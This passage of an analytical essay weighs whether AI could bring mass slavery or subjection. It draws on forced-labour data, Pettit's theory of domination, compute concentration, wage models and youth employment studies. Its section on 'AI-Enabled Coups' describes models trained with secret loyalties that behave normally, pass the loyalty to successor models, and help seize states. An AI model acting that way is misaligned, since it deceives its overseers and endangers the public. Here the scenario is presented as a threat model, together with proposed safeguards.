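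Such captives meet both tests for forced labour, because the recruiters deceived them and the bosses punish refusal. They are usually victims of trafficking as well, recruited or moved by force or fraud so that others could exploit them. Some have described one compound selling them to another. Selling a person is an exercise of a power of ownership, so these cases also meet the 1926 definition of slavery. This does not apply to everyone inside, since some scammers come willingly and can leave.

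Scammers now use AI in the fraud. Former captives have described using ChatGPT to write persuasive messages, and face-swapping software lets scammers impersonate attractive strangers on video calls. The encyclical, as quoted in Good Shepherd's *Pope Leo XIV Firmly Condemns*, also describes traffickers who use messaging, anonymous payments and profiling to recruit and control people. Of the three groups, this one fits Tolentino's words best, because the misuse occurs alongside literal slavery.

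The fraud gangs hold their workers captive with guards and confiscated passports, not with AI, and they were using these methods before modern chatbots were available. Misuse of AI most directly harms the targets of the fraud, who lose their savings but not their freedom.

### Could forced labour ever cover most people?

About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, so the 27.6 million in forced labour equal less than 1 per cent of the workforce. That number would have to grow about 65-fold to reach half of all workers. Only a small fraction of today's total has any link with AI, and the UN's estimates for the scam compounds come to fewer than one worker in 10,000.

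Even if all the workers AI depends on were counted as slaves, which they plainly are not, they would be far from a majority. WageIndicator's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) says that AI depends on tens of millions of workers. Fifty million would be 1.4 per cent of the global workforce. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that all online gig workers, including well-paid programmers and designers, made up no more than about 12 per cent.

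Whether AI will increase these numbers depends on the kind of work. More data centres mean more mining. Demand for data work has been growing, and Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* describes an expanding global workforce. GIZ argues that people must still check even synthetic data, which models generate. In September 2025 Uber began a trial in 12 Indian cities that let drivers earn extra money by labelling data. But AI systems increasingly do simple labelling and moderation, and the developers of the strongest models now want doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge the models' output. So total demand for data work may keep rising for some time while the need for the lowest-paid workers falls.

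There is also an economic reason to doubt that AI would cause mass forced labour. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that landowners turned to serfdom and slavery where labour was scarce, because free workers could demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. AI that can do people's work makes labour less scarce, which reduces the reward for holding anyone captive. The argument isn't conclusive, because AI also lowers the cost of controlling people. Software already times data workers' tasks and flags their idle moments, and a gang or a government could use similar tools to watch far more captives with far fewer guards. In the scam compounds, a chatbot that makes each captive more productive could give the gangs a reason to hold more people, until it can run the whole conversation by itself and they no longer need a captive to type.

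## Subjection to the few who control AI

Estimates of forced labour count people who are compelled to work. Some philosophers think a slave is unfree simply because he has a master, even one who never demands anything. If they are right, most people could become slaves in an important sense while living comfortably and choosing their own work. The small number of forced labourers would then not be evidence against Tolentino's warning.

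### The slave of a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). The title refers to a tradition of political thought dating to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. As Kelly (1999) explains in a review of the book, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does.

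In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference to include taking away one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing checks it, so its holder can use it more or less at will. Even a predictable, well-meaning person can hold such power. Domination is most serious when it extends to choices people need for a decent life in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to make.

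The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out the standard example, in which slaves have a well-meaning master who mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and one who gets better at pleasing the master becomes freer. Republicans find this absurd, because the master could legally start whipping them tomorrow. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit explained that for the Romans being free meant having no boss. His own modern example is a worker who can speak out at election time only because the employer, who could fire the worker for it, chooses not to.

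Critics object that power does not take away anyone's freedom if nobody uses it. William Paley made a similar point in 1785, and several contemporary philosophers argue that people are unfree only to the extent that others are likely to interfere with them. *Being Free, Feeling Free* explains their concern that if the mere possibility of interference destroyed freedom, nobody could ever be free, because rogue police officers, muggers and dictators with nuclear weapons could interfere with anyone at any time.

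Pettit replied in 1997 that a master's exceptional kindness and a law that strips the master of power can both make interference unlikely, but only the law leaves people without a master. He does not ask for perfect protection against muggers. He now suggests that people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

This reply shows that the two views lead to different remedies, but it does not refute the critics' account of freedom. The critics could agree that the kind master's slaves badly need protection and say that the slaves lack security or equal standing rather than freedom. Kelly also doubts that the practical difference is large, since many liberals who define freedom as non-interference would support the same constitutional safeguards.

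### A city that relies on one firm

In a hypothetical city, one firm's AI pays almost everyone's wages, decides benefit claims, and selects and writes the local news. The firm's owner is decent and has never interfered. Wages arrive on time, benefit decisions are fair, and the news is accurate.

A nurse in this city wants to campaign against renewing the firm's contract. The owner could hold up her wages, reject her sister's benefit claim or keep the campaign out of the news. A private message hinting at any of these might be enough to stop her. Pettit would say that she is not free if only the owner's good character prevents such interference, because she then campaigns with the owner's permission. Someone who counts only actual interference would say that, until the owner acts, she is as free as if the firm did not exist.

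Now suppose a court can order the firm to pay her within a day, outside auditors can see whenever someone overrides the system, and the city keeps a second supplier ready. These changes to the institutions around the firm make the nurse freer because she no longer depends on the owner's goodwill, even though the owner is no kinder and the software is the same.

Even people who care only about the likelihood of interference have reason to prefer the second arrangement. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the owner turns vindictive or a vindictive person takes over the firm. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one bad year in a 40-year working life is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. A kind owner is weak protection over that long, so the philosophical dispute matters less here than it first appears.

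Niko Kolodny, the philosopher whom Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks the more serious wrong is for one person to rank beneath another. On his account, this requires a real relationship between human beings and some recognition of the inequality, such as the weaker party's fear or gratitude. Kolodny would probably not regard most residents as the owner's inferiors, because they have never met the owner or thought about the matter, and it makes no sense to rank a person beneath a company. Pettit would say that the owner dominates them whether or not they notice, as long as the owner knows about the power.

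The residents are far from being slaves in the legal sense. The owner cannot sell them or claim their labour, and they can leave the city. But domination comes in degrees, and slavery is the extreme case. Calling the residents slaves is an understandable exaggeration, and it would become less of one as the firm took over more of their lives and moving away became harder.

*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to AI companies and recommends giving users some "counter-control" over the algorithms they deal with. It is optimistic partly because customers like having control over their data, which gives companies a commercial incentive to provide it. But a company that grants control to attract customers can withdraw it when it no longer attracts them, so users would still depend on the company's goodwill, like slaves with a kind master.

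### The argument for mass subjection

Getting from one city to most of humanity takes three premises:

1. A few people will control the strongest AI.
2. That control will give them power over everyone else.
3. Everyone else will lack the means to resist or to leave.

If all three are true, most people will live under a power that they cannot check, which is domination on Pettit's definition. Tolentino has not made this argument, though other people involved with the encyclical have expressed parts of it. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) lists among the pope's warnings that a small number of actors hold the data, computing power and regulatory influence. At the encyclical's launch on 25 May, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) spoke of a "new imperium" and asked how people can resist concentrations of power "in the hands of the few". Leo XIV (2026) said there that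 AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from the thinking that makes it an instrument of domination.

Pettit's argument does not fit neatly with the cardinal's warning, which is about misuse. On Pettit's account, people could lose their freedom under a kind owner, before any misuse occurred. There would be misuse if someone used AI to seize that power or abused it afterwards.

### Who controls the strongest models

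AI depends on computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, and their share has been shrinking. These estimates do not capture every owner, but the gap is so wide that small errors would not change the overall picture.

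Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats who owns computing power and who uses it as separate influences on the future of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some of the strongest models, rent almost all of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* adds that much of Google's capacity is unavailable to its own AI lab because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work.

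The companies that own computing power and the AI developers that rent it therefore share power over AI, and each can hurt the other. Google and Amazon could cut off Anthropic, but they would lose a very large customer. OpenAI rents mainly from three companies, so none of them can shut it down alone. The five big owners hold about 14 per cent each on average, which is closer to a city with several rival suppliers than to a city with one. It would become much more like the latter if the companies merged, colluded or took orders from the same government.

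The companies' unreleased models are harder to assess. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told the leaders of the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what these models can do. The groups were lobbying for stricter rules, but an episode in early December supports their claim. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods. That was responsible, but the decision was theirs, so for a time everyone who relies on encryption depended on the good character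 of two companies.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the hold of the leading companies. By December 2026 the best of them were some months behind the strongest closed models. Such a model would work well enough for wages, benefits and local news, and no company could switch off the city's copy. But in a contest over cyberattack or weapons design, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Running a model for a whole population also takes a lot of computing power, which most cities would have to rent.

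A few competing companies control the strongest AI, but they do not control AI in general. How much this matters depends on what the strongest models let their owners do that other models do not.

### Power without soldiers or officials

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how control of AI could become control of a country. The research organisation Forethought published it in April 2025. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a state alone. A plotter needs soldiers to fire, officials to process orders and engineers to keep things running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

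AI that could do these people's jobs would remove their power to refuse. A leader could replace reluctant staff with systems that follow instructions, and would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to take part in something illegal. AI differs in this way from earlier tools of power such as the tank, which makes each soldier deadlier but still needs a crew who might refuse to drive it.

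Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which the danger could arise:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state or company gets AI systems that obey that person above the law, and puts them to work in the army or the civil service.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to behave normally while serving a hidden master. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments that bought the systems would be installing the plotter's agents themselves.
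- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps a much stronger model to itself, perhaps after using AI to speed up its own AI research. It can then do in secret the work of a huge expert staff in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

They describe several routes to power. One is a military coup in which plotters command, corrupt or hack automated forces. The plotters may not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. A private group could also build its own military strength, using AI to design weapons and robots to make them. Or an elected leader could dismantle checks on power from within and replace officials who object.

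The argument about refusal is persuasive because it only requires AI systems to be competent and obedient, not brilliant, and to fill enough of the positions that people used to hold. But armies and ministries will take time to hand over that many jobs. Until they do, human soldiers can still refuse orders and can also fight the machines.

Exclusive access to AI could matter sooner. The cryptography disclosures suggest that a company can have a militarily useful capability before outsiders know it exists. Its employees could still blow the whistle, although the company could replace some of them with AI too. Anyone plotting a coup would also need to trust the AI to help carry it out, and an AI with its own aims might harm the plotter before anyone else.

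The three authors propose safeguards for each danger. Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with more than one party. Governments should require military AI to obey the law and avoid placing it all under one person's control. For Pettit, these measures would matter even if nobody was planning a coup. A company head who knew that the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the company would dominate the country, however well that person behaved.

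A coup in one country would not subject most of humanity. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and China and India together have only a little over a third. To dominate a majority, the coup's leaders would have to overpower or intimidate many other states, some with nuclear weapons, or similar coups would have to succeed in several countries. Either might be possible with a large enough lead in AI, but the argument would then depend on much more than a domestic coup.

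### Whether people could resist or leave

Competition lets people leave a supplier they dislike, as long as there are several good ones and switching is easy. An employer who dislikes one payroll system can buy another, but someone claiming benefits can't switch as easily because the government chooses the supplier. Competition also protects people who have something to offer the companies, so anyone who loses bargaining power as a worker will probably have less as a customer too. Google rents computing power to Anthropic while building rival models, so customers who switch from Google to Anthropic may still be paying Google indirectly.

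Elections are a stronger check, since a government can tax a company, break it up or take it over. But they only help people who can vote where the company is based, and most people in the world have no vote on how the United States governs the five companies that own most AI computing power. Their own governments can regulate what the companies sell locally, but a company may leave a small country that makes heavy demands. Leo described this dependence of poorer nations to Catholic legislators in August.

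Many people depend on American AI law, which was still unsettled in December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would partly address ARI's complaint about unreleased models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

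None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from a few months earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have suspended such laws for three years. Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

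Three US states have passed laws covering AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, or about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers. An Illinois law will require independent audits every year from 2028. The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

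These measures mainly produce information. In the imagined city, the nurse would get the auditors but not the court that could order the firm to pay her. Auditors help if voters, journalists or judges can act on their findings, and protected whistleblowers could expose a secret loyalty that no audit would catch. But the state laws target catastrophic accidents and misuse. They would do little about an owner who quietly punished a critic, so ordinary employment, privacy and competition law would have to deal with that.

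A power to block models would be a stronger check, but whoever holds it could abuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the US Federal Reserve to explain when officials can have discretion without threatening freedom. The agency must answer for whether it pursues publicly known goals by permitted means. An AI regulator would need similar limits, including a right of appeal to the courts. Otherwise a president could block every model except the one built by a loyal company, giving a small group the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

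The companies also try to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model's release. A company that helps write its own rules has more say over the checks on its power than the people those checks are meant to protect, although lobbying is legal and lawmakers were free to ignore the draft.

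The claim that people will be unable to resist or leave is currently the weakest of the three premises, at least for citizens of rich democracies, who have courts, elections and a choice of suppliers. Legislators in both American parties also now support stronger controls. The claim is more plausible for the majority of humanity, who live in countries with little computing power and no influence over the US government.

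### The Rome conference of December 2026

Catholics discussed the same questions on 3 December at a conference on AI, freedom and the economic common good at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. The Acton Institute, an American think tank that defends free markets on religious grounds, organised it. Adibuah (2026), in *Conferência em Roma debate se a humanidade vai se render*, describes it as a debate about whether humanity will surrender to AI. Cardinal Fabio Baggio read a message in which Leo XIV asked that technology continue to serve the human person and that everyone share its benefits.

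A prominent theme was who gains from AI and how it affects the balance of power. Father Michael Baggot saw a real risk that power and interests would become concentrated, and wanted technology to serve people rather than dominate them. Luis Ball, a Venezuelan-American entrepreneur, was more hopeful and said that AI in healthcare is making society more equal in many ways by giving people better diagnoses. Better diagnoses are a good reason to want AI and may make patients less dependent on a particular doctor, but they don't answer Baggot's concern, because those who dominate people can also give them excellent medical care. Other speakers had a different worry, that people would give up their own agency without anyone forcing them to.

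Father Robert Sirico, the institute's founder, argued that the design of AI, as well as its regulation, should reflect subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. In the imagined city, employers might run their own payroll systems and the council might use its own copy of an open-weight model to assess benefits. No single owner could then interfere in everyone's life at once. The council could still mistreat people who depended on it for benefits, so they would need to be able to appeal to a court and vote the council out.

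## Losing work and the power that comes from being needed

People can bargain with a powerful company or government as long as it needs their work. A master needs a slave's work too, but Aristotle saw that machines might change this. In *Politics*, he defended slavery and described the slave as a living possession, a tool that could handle other tools. He then imagined tools that worked by themselves, like the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which rolled into the gods' assembly unaided. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". In Benjamin Jowett's translation, reproduced by Classical Wisdom, "want" means "need".

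AI is coming close to the tools Aristotle imagined, so his remark, like Domar's argument about scarce labour, counts against reading Tolentino's warning literally. But Aristotle did not ask what would happen to slaves once their masters no longer needed them.

### Excluded or enslaved

A master who wants a slave's work has to keep the slave alive and fit enough to do it. The slave therefore has a little power to resist, by working slowly, breaking things or running away. People whose work nobody wants take no orders, but nobody has a commercial reason to feed them and they have nothing to withhold. Their exclusion is different from slavery and can be worse. The economist Joan Robinson observed in 1962 that workers are more miserable when no capitalist exploits them than when one does.

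Some slaves in ancient Rome passed from one condition to the other. According to the biographer Suetonius, some masters abandoned sick and worn-out slaves on an island in the Tiber to avoid the trouble of treating them. The emperor Claudius decreed that these slaves were free, and that those who recovered need not go back to their masters. The freed slaves no longer had anyone responsible for them.

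People shut out of work might still rightly be called slaves if they live at someone else's discretion. A person without wages has to live on savings, family, charity or payments from the state. If the giver can stop the payments at will, the recipient has to keep the giver happy. This is domination in Pettit's sense, even if the money always arrives.

Much therefore depends on how secure the payments are. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Alaskans had less of a right to their dividend than many had supposed, but they could still vote. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore the full dividend.

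Few people would call Alaskans slaves, since most have other income and all adult citizens can help vote out the governor. The comparison would be much fairer if the dividend were all they had to live on and they had no vote and no court to turn to. Even then, whoever paid it would not be claiming their labour or selling them. "Dependant" would be more exact, but "slave" would at least convey how much power the payer had.

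### How a cheaper machine weakens a worker

Suppose a translator does work worth 120 a day to an agency and could earn 60 a day in another job. Any wage between 60 and 120 leaves both sides better off, and they settle on 100. An AI system that does the same work for 150 a day makes no difference to her.

Then the price of the AI system falls to 30. The agency will no longer pay anyone more than 30 for the same work, so she takes the job at 60. She has lost 40 a day, but she still has a wage and an employer who needs her. She loses no more than that as long as AI can't also do the other job. Once it can, the cost of AI limits what she can earn anywhere.

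At 3 a day, she could live on her wage only if prices had fallen almost as much as her wage had. Some prices would fall a lot, because AI would make many services cheaper to provide. Rent and food prices are less likely to fall, because they depend on land and energy, which data centres also use.

Strikes lose force in the same way. Before AI, each translator on strike costs the agency 20 a day, because it loses work worth 120 and saves a wage of 100. Suppose AI can then do the same work for 30 a day, and the translators have kept their jobs by accepting 25. If they strike, the agency switches to AI and loses only 5 a day for each of them. That loss can never exceed the price of the AI, so if the price falls to 3, the agency may barely notice a strike.

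Soldiers and citizens have also put pressure on governments by refusing to cooperate. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC, when the patricians needed them to fight, and returned only after winning their own officials, the tribunes. If the patricians had had an automated army, they would not have needed the plebeians to fight and could have let them leave.

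The last step is a fall in tax revenue from wages. At a rate of 25 per cent, the government collects 25 a day on a wage of 100, 7.50 on a wage of 30 and 0.75 on a wage of 3. It can make up the loss by taxing the businesses that now do the work more cheaply. But as its revenue shifts from the wages of millions of people to the profits of a few companies, it has less financial reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content, and more to please the companies' owners.

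Any step in this chain could fail to happen. Most obviously, AI may do only part of a job. If it drafts every translation but the agency still needs someone to check contracts and answer for mistakes, that person gets through far more work and may earn more than before. The outcome is bleak only if no part of the job still needs a person.

### Wages when machines can do all work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which no such part is left. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the value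 of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and the share of national income that goes to workers (the labour share) falls towards zero.

A simplified version shows how these results fit together. Let *C* be the amount of computing power, *L* the number of workers and *k* the computing power needed to do one worker's job. In the long run, output is proportional to *C* + *kL*, because people and computers do interchangeable work. The wage equals what an extra worker adds to output, which is the same as what *k* more units of computing power would add. The labour share is *kL* / (*C* + *kL*).

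If there are 100 workers and *k* is 1, workers receive half of all income when there are 100 units of computing power, 10 per cent when there are 900, and 1 per cent when there are 9,900. Their wage is the same in all three cases, so they are no poorer, but they become less important to production. If all 100 stopped work, output would halve in the first case and fall by 1 per cent in the last.

The wage does fall if engineers find a way to do a person's job with less computing power. Cutting *k* to a tenth cuts the wage to a tenth, which could lower the translator's ceiling from 30 to 3. Workers in this model could therefore be comfortable or destitute, but in either case a general strike would achieve very little.

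Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as suggesting that companies may never automate many of today's jobs, because growth doesn't depend on them and computing power has more valuable uses. That would help employment more than workers' bargaining power, since workers would be keeping jobs that little depends on.

The model makes two strong assumptions, that AI can do every kind of valuable work and that computing power will keep growing until it far exceeds what people can contribute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's economic definition of AGI and describe the results as predictions about a world with "abundant computing resources". If chips or electricity stay scarce, computing power stays valuable, and so does labour that can replace it. Restrepo's results also describe the long run, and people could fare much worse or better before then.

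### What governments would owe people they don't need

The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, draws political conclusions from a similar premise. It starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies. Such governments depend less on a skilled population for their income. Drago and Laine argue that companies and governments with labour-replacing AI would be in the same position on a larger scale. They would stop paying for schools, salaries and unemployment benefits because these would no longer bring a return.

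They expect the change to begin with what they call pyramid replacement, in which companies stop hiring at the bottom and layoffs then move up through the ranks. An earlier essay that the series reworks, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. Its main concern is that society would have less reason to care about people at all, a broader worry than the gap between rich and poor.

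Companies' need for customers would protect people who lost their jobs only if those people had money from another source. People without an income cannot buy much, and companies and their owners can sell to one another.

Norway is a well-known exception to the comparison with oil states. It found large oil deposits in 1969, saves much of the proceeds in a public fund and still has a generous welfare state. It already had elections, courts and a competent civil service when the money came, which suggests that countries with good institutions can resist the curse. But Norway is an imperfect test because it has always needed its workers. Drago and Laine's argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all labour and people in power invest in citizens mainly for the return. The curse weakens to the extent that elections or conscience also motivate them.

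In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies needed workers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and only people could make songs and stories. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence in each area, and losing it in one makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, a company that has automated its work can spend the savings on lobbying, and a government that depends on the company's taxes is more likely to listen.

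They conclude that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a lasting loss of human control over the future. This would not require a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Their scenario is further from slavery than Drago and Laine's in one respect, because it may have no masters. Executives and presidents could lose control of the process too, after adopting AI to keep up with their rivals.

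Like *The Intelligence Curse*, this argument assumes that AI can do most of what people do at a competitive cost. It also assumes that anyone who keeps people in their roles will lose to someone who doesn't, and that people will fail to agree on limits in time. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, objects that such accounts take for granted that technology will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence.

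That is a serious weakness. Millions of people losing their livelihoods would probably notice, and they could use their remaining influence to tax AI, restrict it or block new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that each step would look small and useful, and that a country which stopped would fall behind the others. Resistance seems likely to make the process uneven. Whether it could stop the process would depend on how much people could still disrupt by the time they acted, and the example of the translator's strike shows how that power could weaken.

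### New work, shares and votes

Historically, the best reply to such fears has been that new work appears. Machines have replaced weavers, ploughmen and telephone operators, yet most adults still have jobs, at far higher wages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, attribute this record to "the generality of human capability". People could move to work that machines couldn't do.

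This explanation of the long and impressive record doesn't apply to Restrepo's world, where AI is at least as general as people. New tasks would appear there too, but AI could do them. Some work might survive because customers want a human to do it, as they may with priests, nurses and footballers. It is hard to know how many people such jobs could support, especially if most customers had lost their own incomes.

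Another reply is that people could own part of what replaces them. In the simplified economy with 900 units of computing power, the 100 workers would double their income if they owned 100 of those units between them. Ownership would also leave them less dependent on someone else's discretion than a handout would, since courts protect property and owners don't have to please a giver. But the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and most people in the world own none. Governments could give citizens shares or build up public funds, which would be easier while workers could still press for it.

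Redistribution through taxes and benefits doesn't require anyone to own shares, and an economy with abundant AI would have plenty to redistribute. It does require a government that wants to redistribute, so the crucial reply is that people who lose their jobs can still vote.

Pensioners are good evidence that political power does not come only from being needed at work. They do little paid work, but politicians in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. If most adults lost their wages, people who lived on public money would form an electoral majority.

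But pensioners have allies in workers, whom governments do need. Workers pay for pensions, expect to draw their own later and have parents who depend on pensions. Elections also rely on losers leaving office, and leaders who might prefer to stay have had to consider that workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders. The vote protects people well while they keep some of that leverage. If they had none, it is less certain what would enforce an election result, and many people today live in countries without free elections.

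### Young workers in the United States

The scenarios above concern AI that can do nearly everything, so evidence from 2026 can only show whether something like their first stage has begun. The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

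They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

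Several findings fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners. The gap comes from reduced hiring, while departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Young people's employment declined in occupations where AI is mostly used to automate tasks, but there was no similar pattern where it is mostly used to assist workers. Their employment also declined in occupations that rely on book knowledge, while older workers did better in jobs that depend on experience.

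Base pay has hardly adjusted. This is consistent with the wage ceiling, because an agency that can get a translation for 30 can leave a post empty rather than offer a graduate 30, and the graduate then never appears in the payroll records. Drago and Laine also expect pyramid replacement to start with a freeze on junior hiring, though an ordinary slowdown often starts that way too.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their findings, the three economists say that these are descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. They have good reason to be cautious, because some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample also leans towards larger firms and includes only those that survived.

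The most difficult question is whether to adjust for education. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the proportion of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to about 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI could therefore explain much of the pattern. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what they studied, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

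According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. The brief dates these falls from 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so any fall that began much earlier probably had another cause.

### France and Canada

French data show a comparable pattern in hiring. In October 2026 the Banque de France, with the business school HEC, published a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts had fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This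 gap of 20.8 percentage points was smaller among older workers. The headline in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people.

The 28.3 per cent fall is in the number of young people starting jobs, not the number at work. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer posts to fill, so hiring can drop sharply while the workforce stays the same size. Firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The fall of 7.5 per cent in the least exposed occupations also suggests that something besides AI was holding back recruitment.

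In France, a permanent contract is much harder to end than a temporary one and often helps its holder rent a home or borrow money. A generation that gets fewer permanent contracts loses some security even if it finds other work. This would weaken young people's position, but they would still be needed.

*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, published by MoneySense, covers a Statistics Canada study that found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and December 2025, total employment grew in both more and less exposed jobs, though more slowly for younger and less educated workers. AI may still have had a small effect, which could be hard to separate from that of a weak job market. But the study shows that young people can have trouble finding work for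 reasons that have little to do with AI, which makes the American and French gaps harder to interpret.

All these comparisons set exposed jobs against unexposed ones, so they can miss effects that reach both. If young people who would have become programmers take jobs in shops instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, and the gap between them overstates the total loss. If AI reduces spending throughout the economy, both groups lose jobs and the gap understates the loss. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology.

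### The American labour share

The labour share is more directly relevant to Restrepo's prediction. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of gross domestic income, a smaller share than at the end of the twentieth century.

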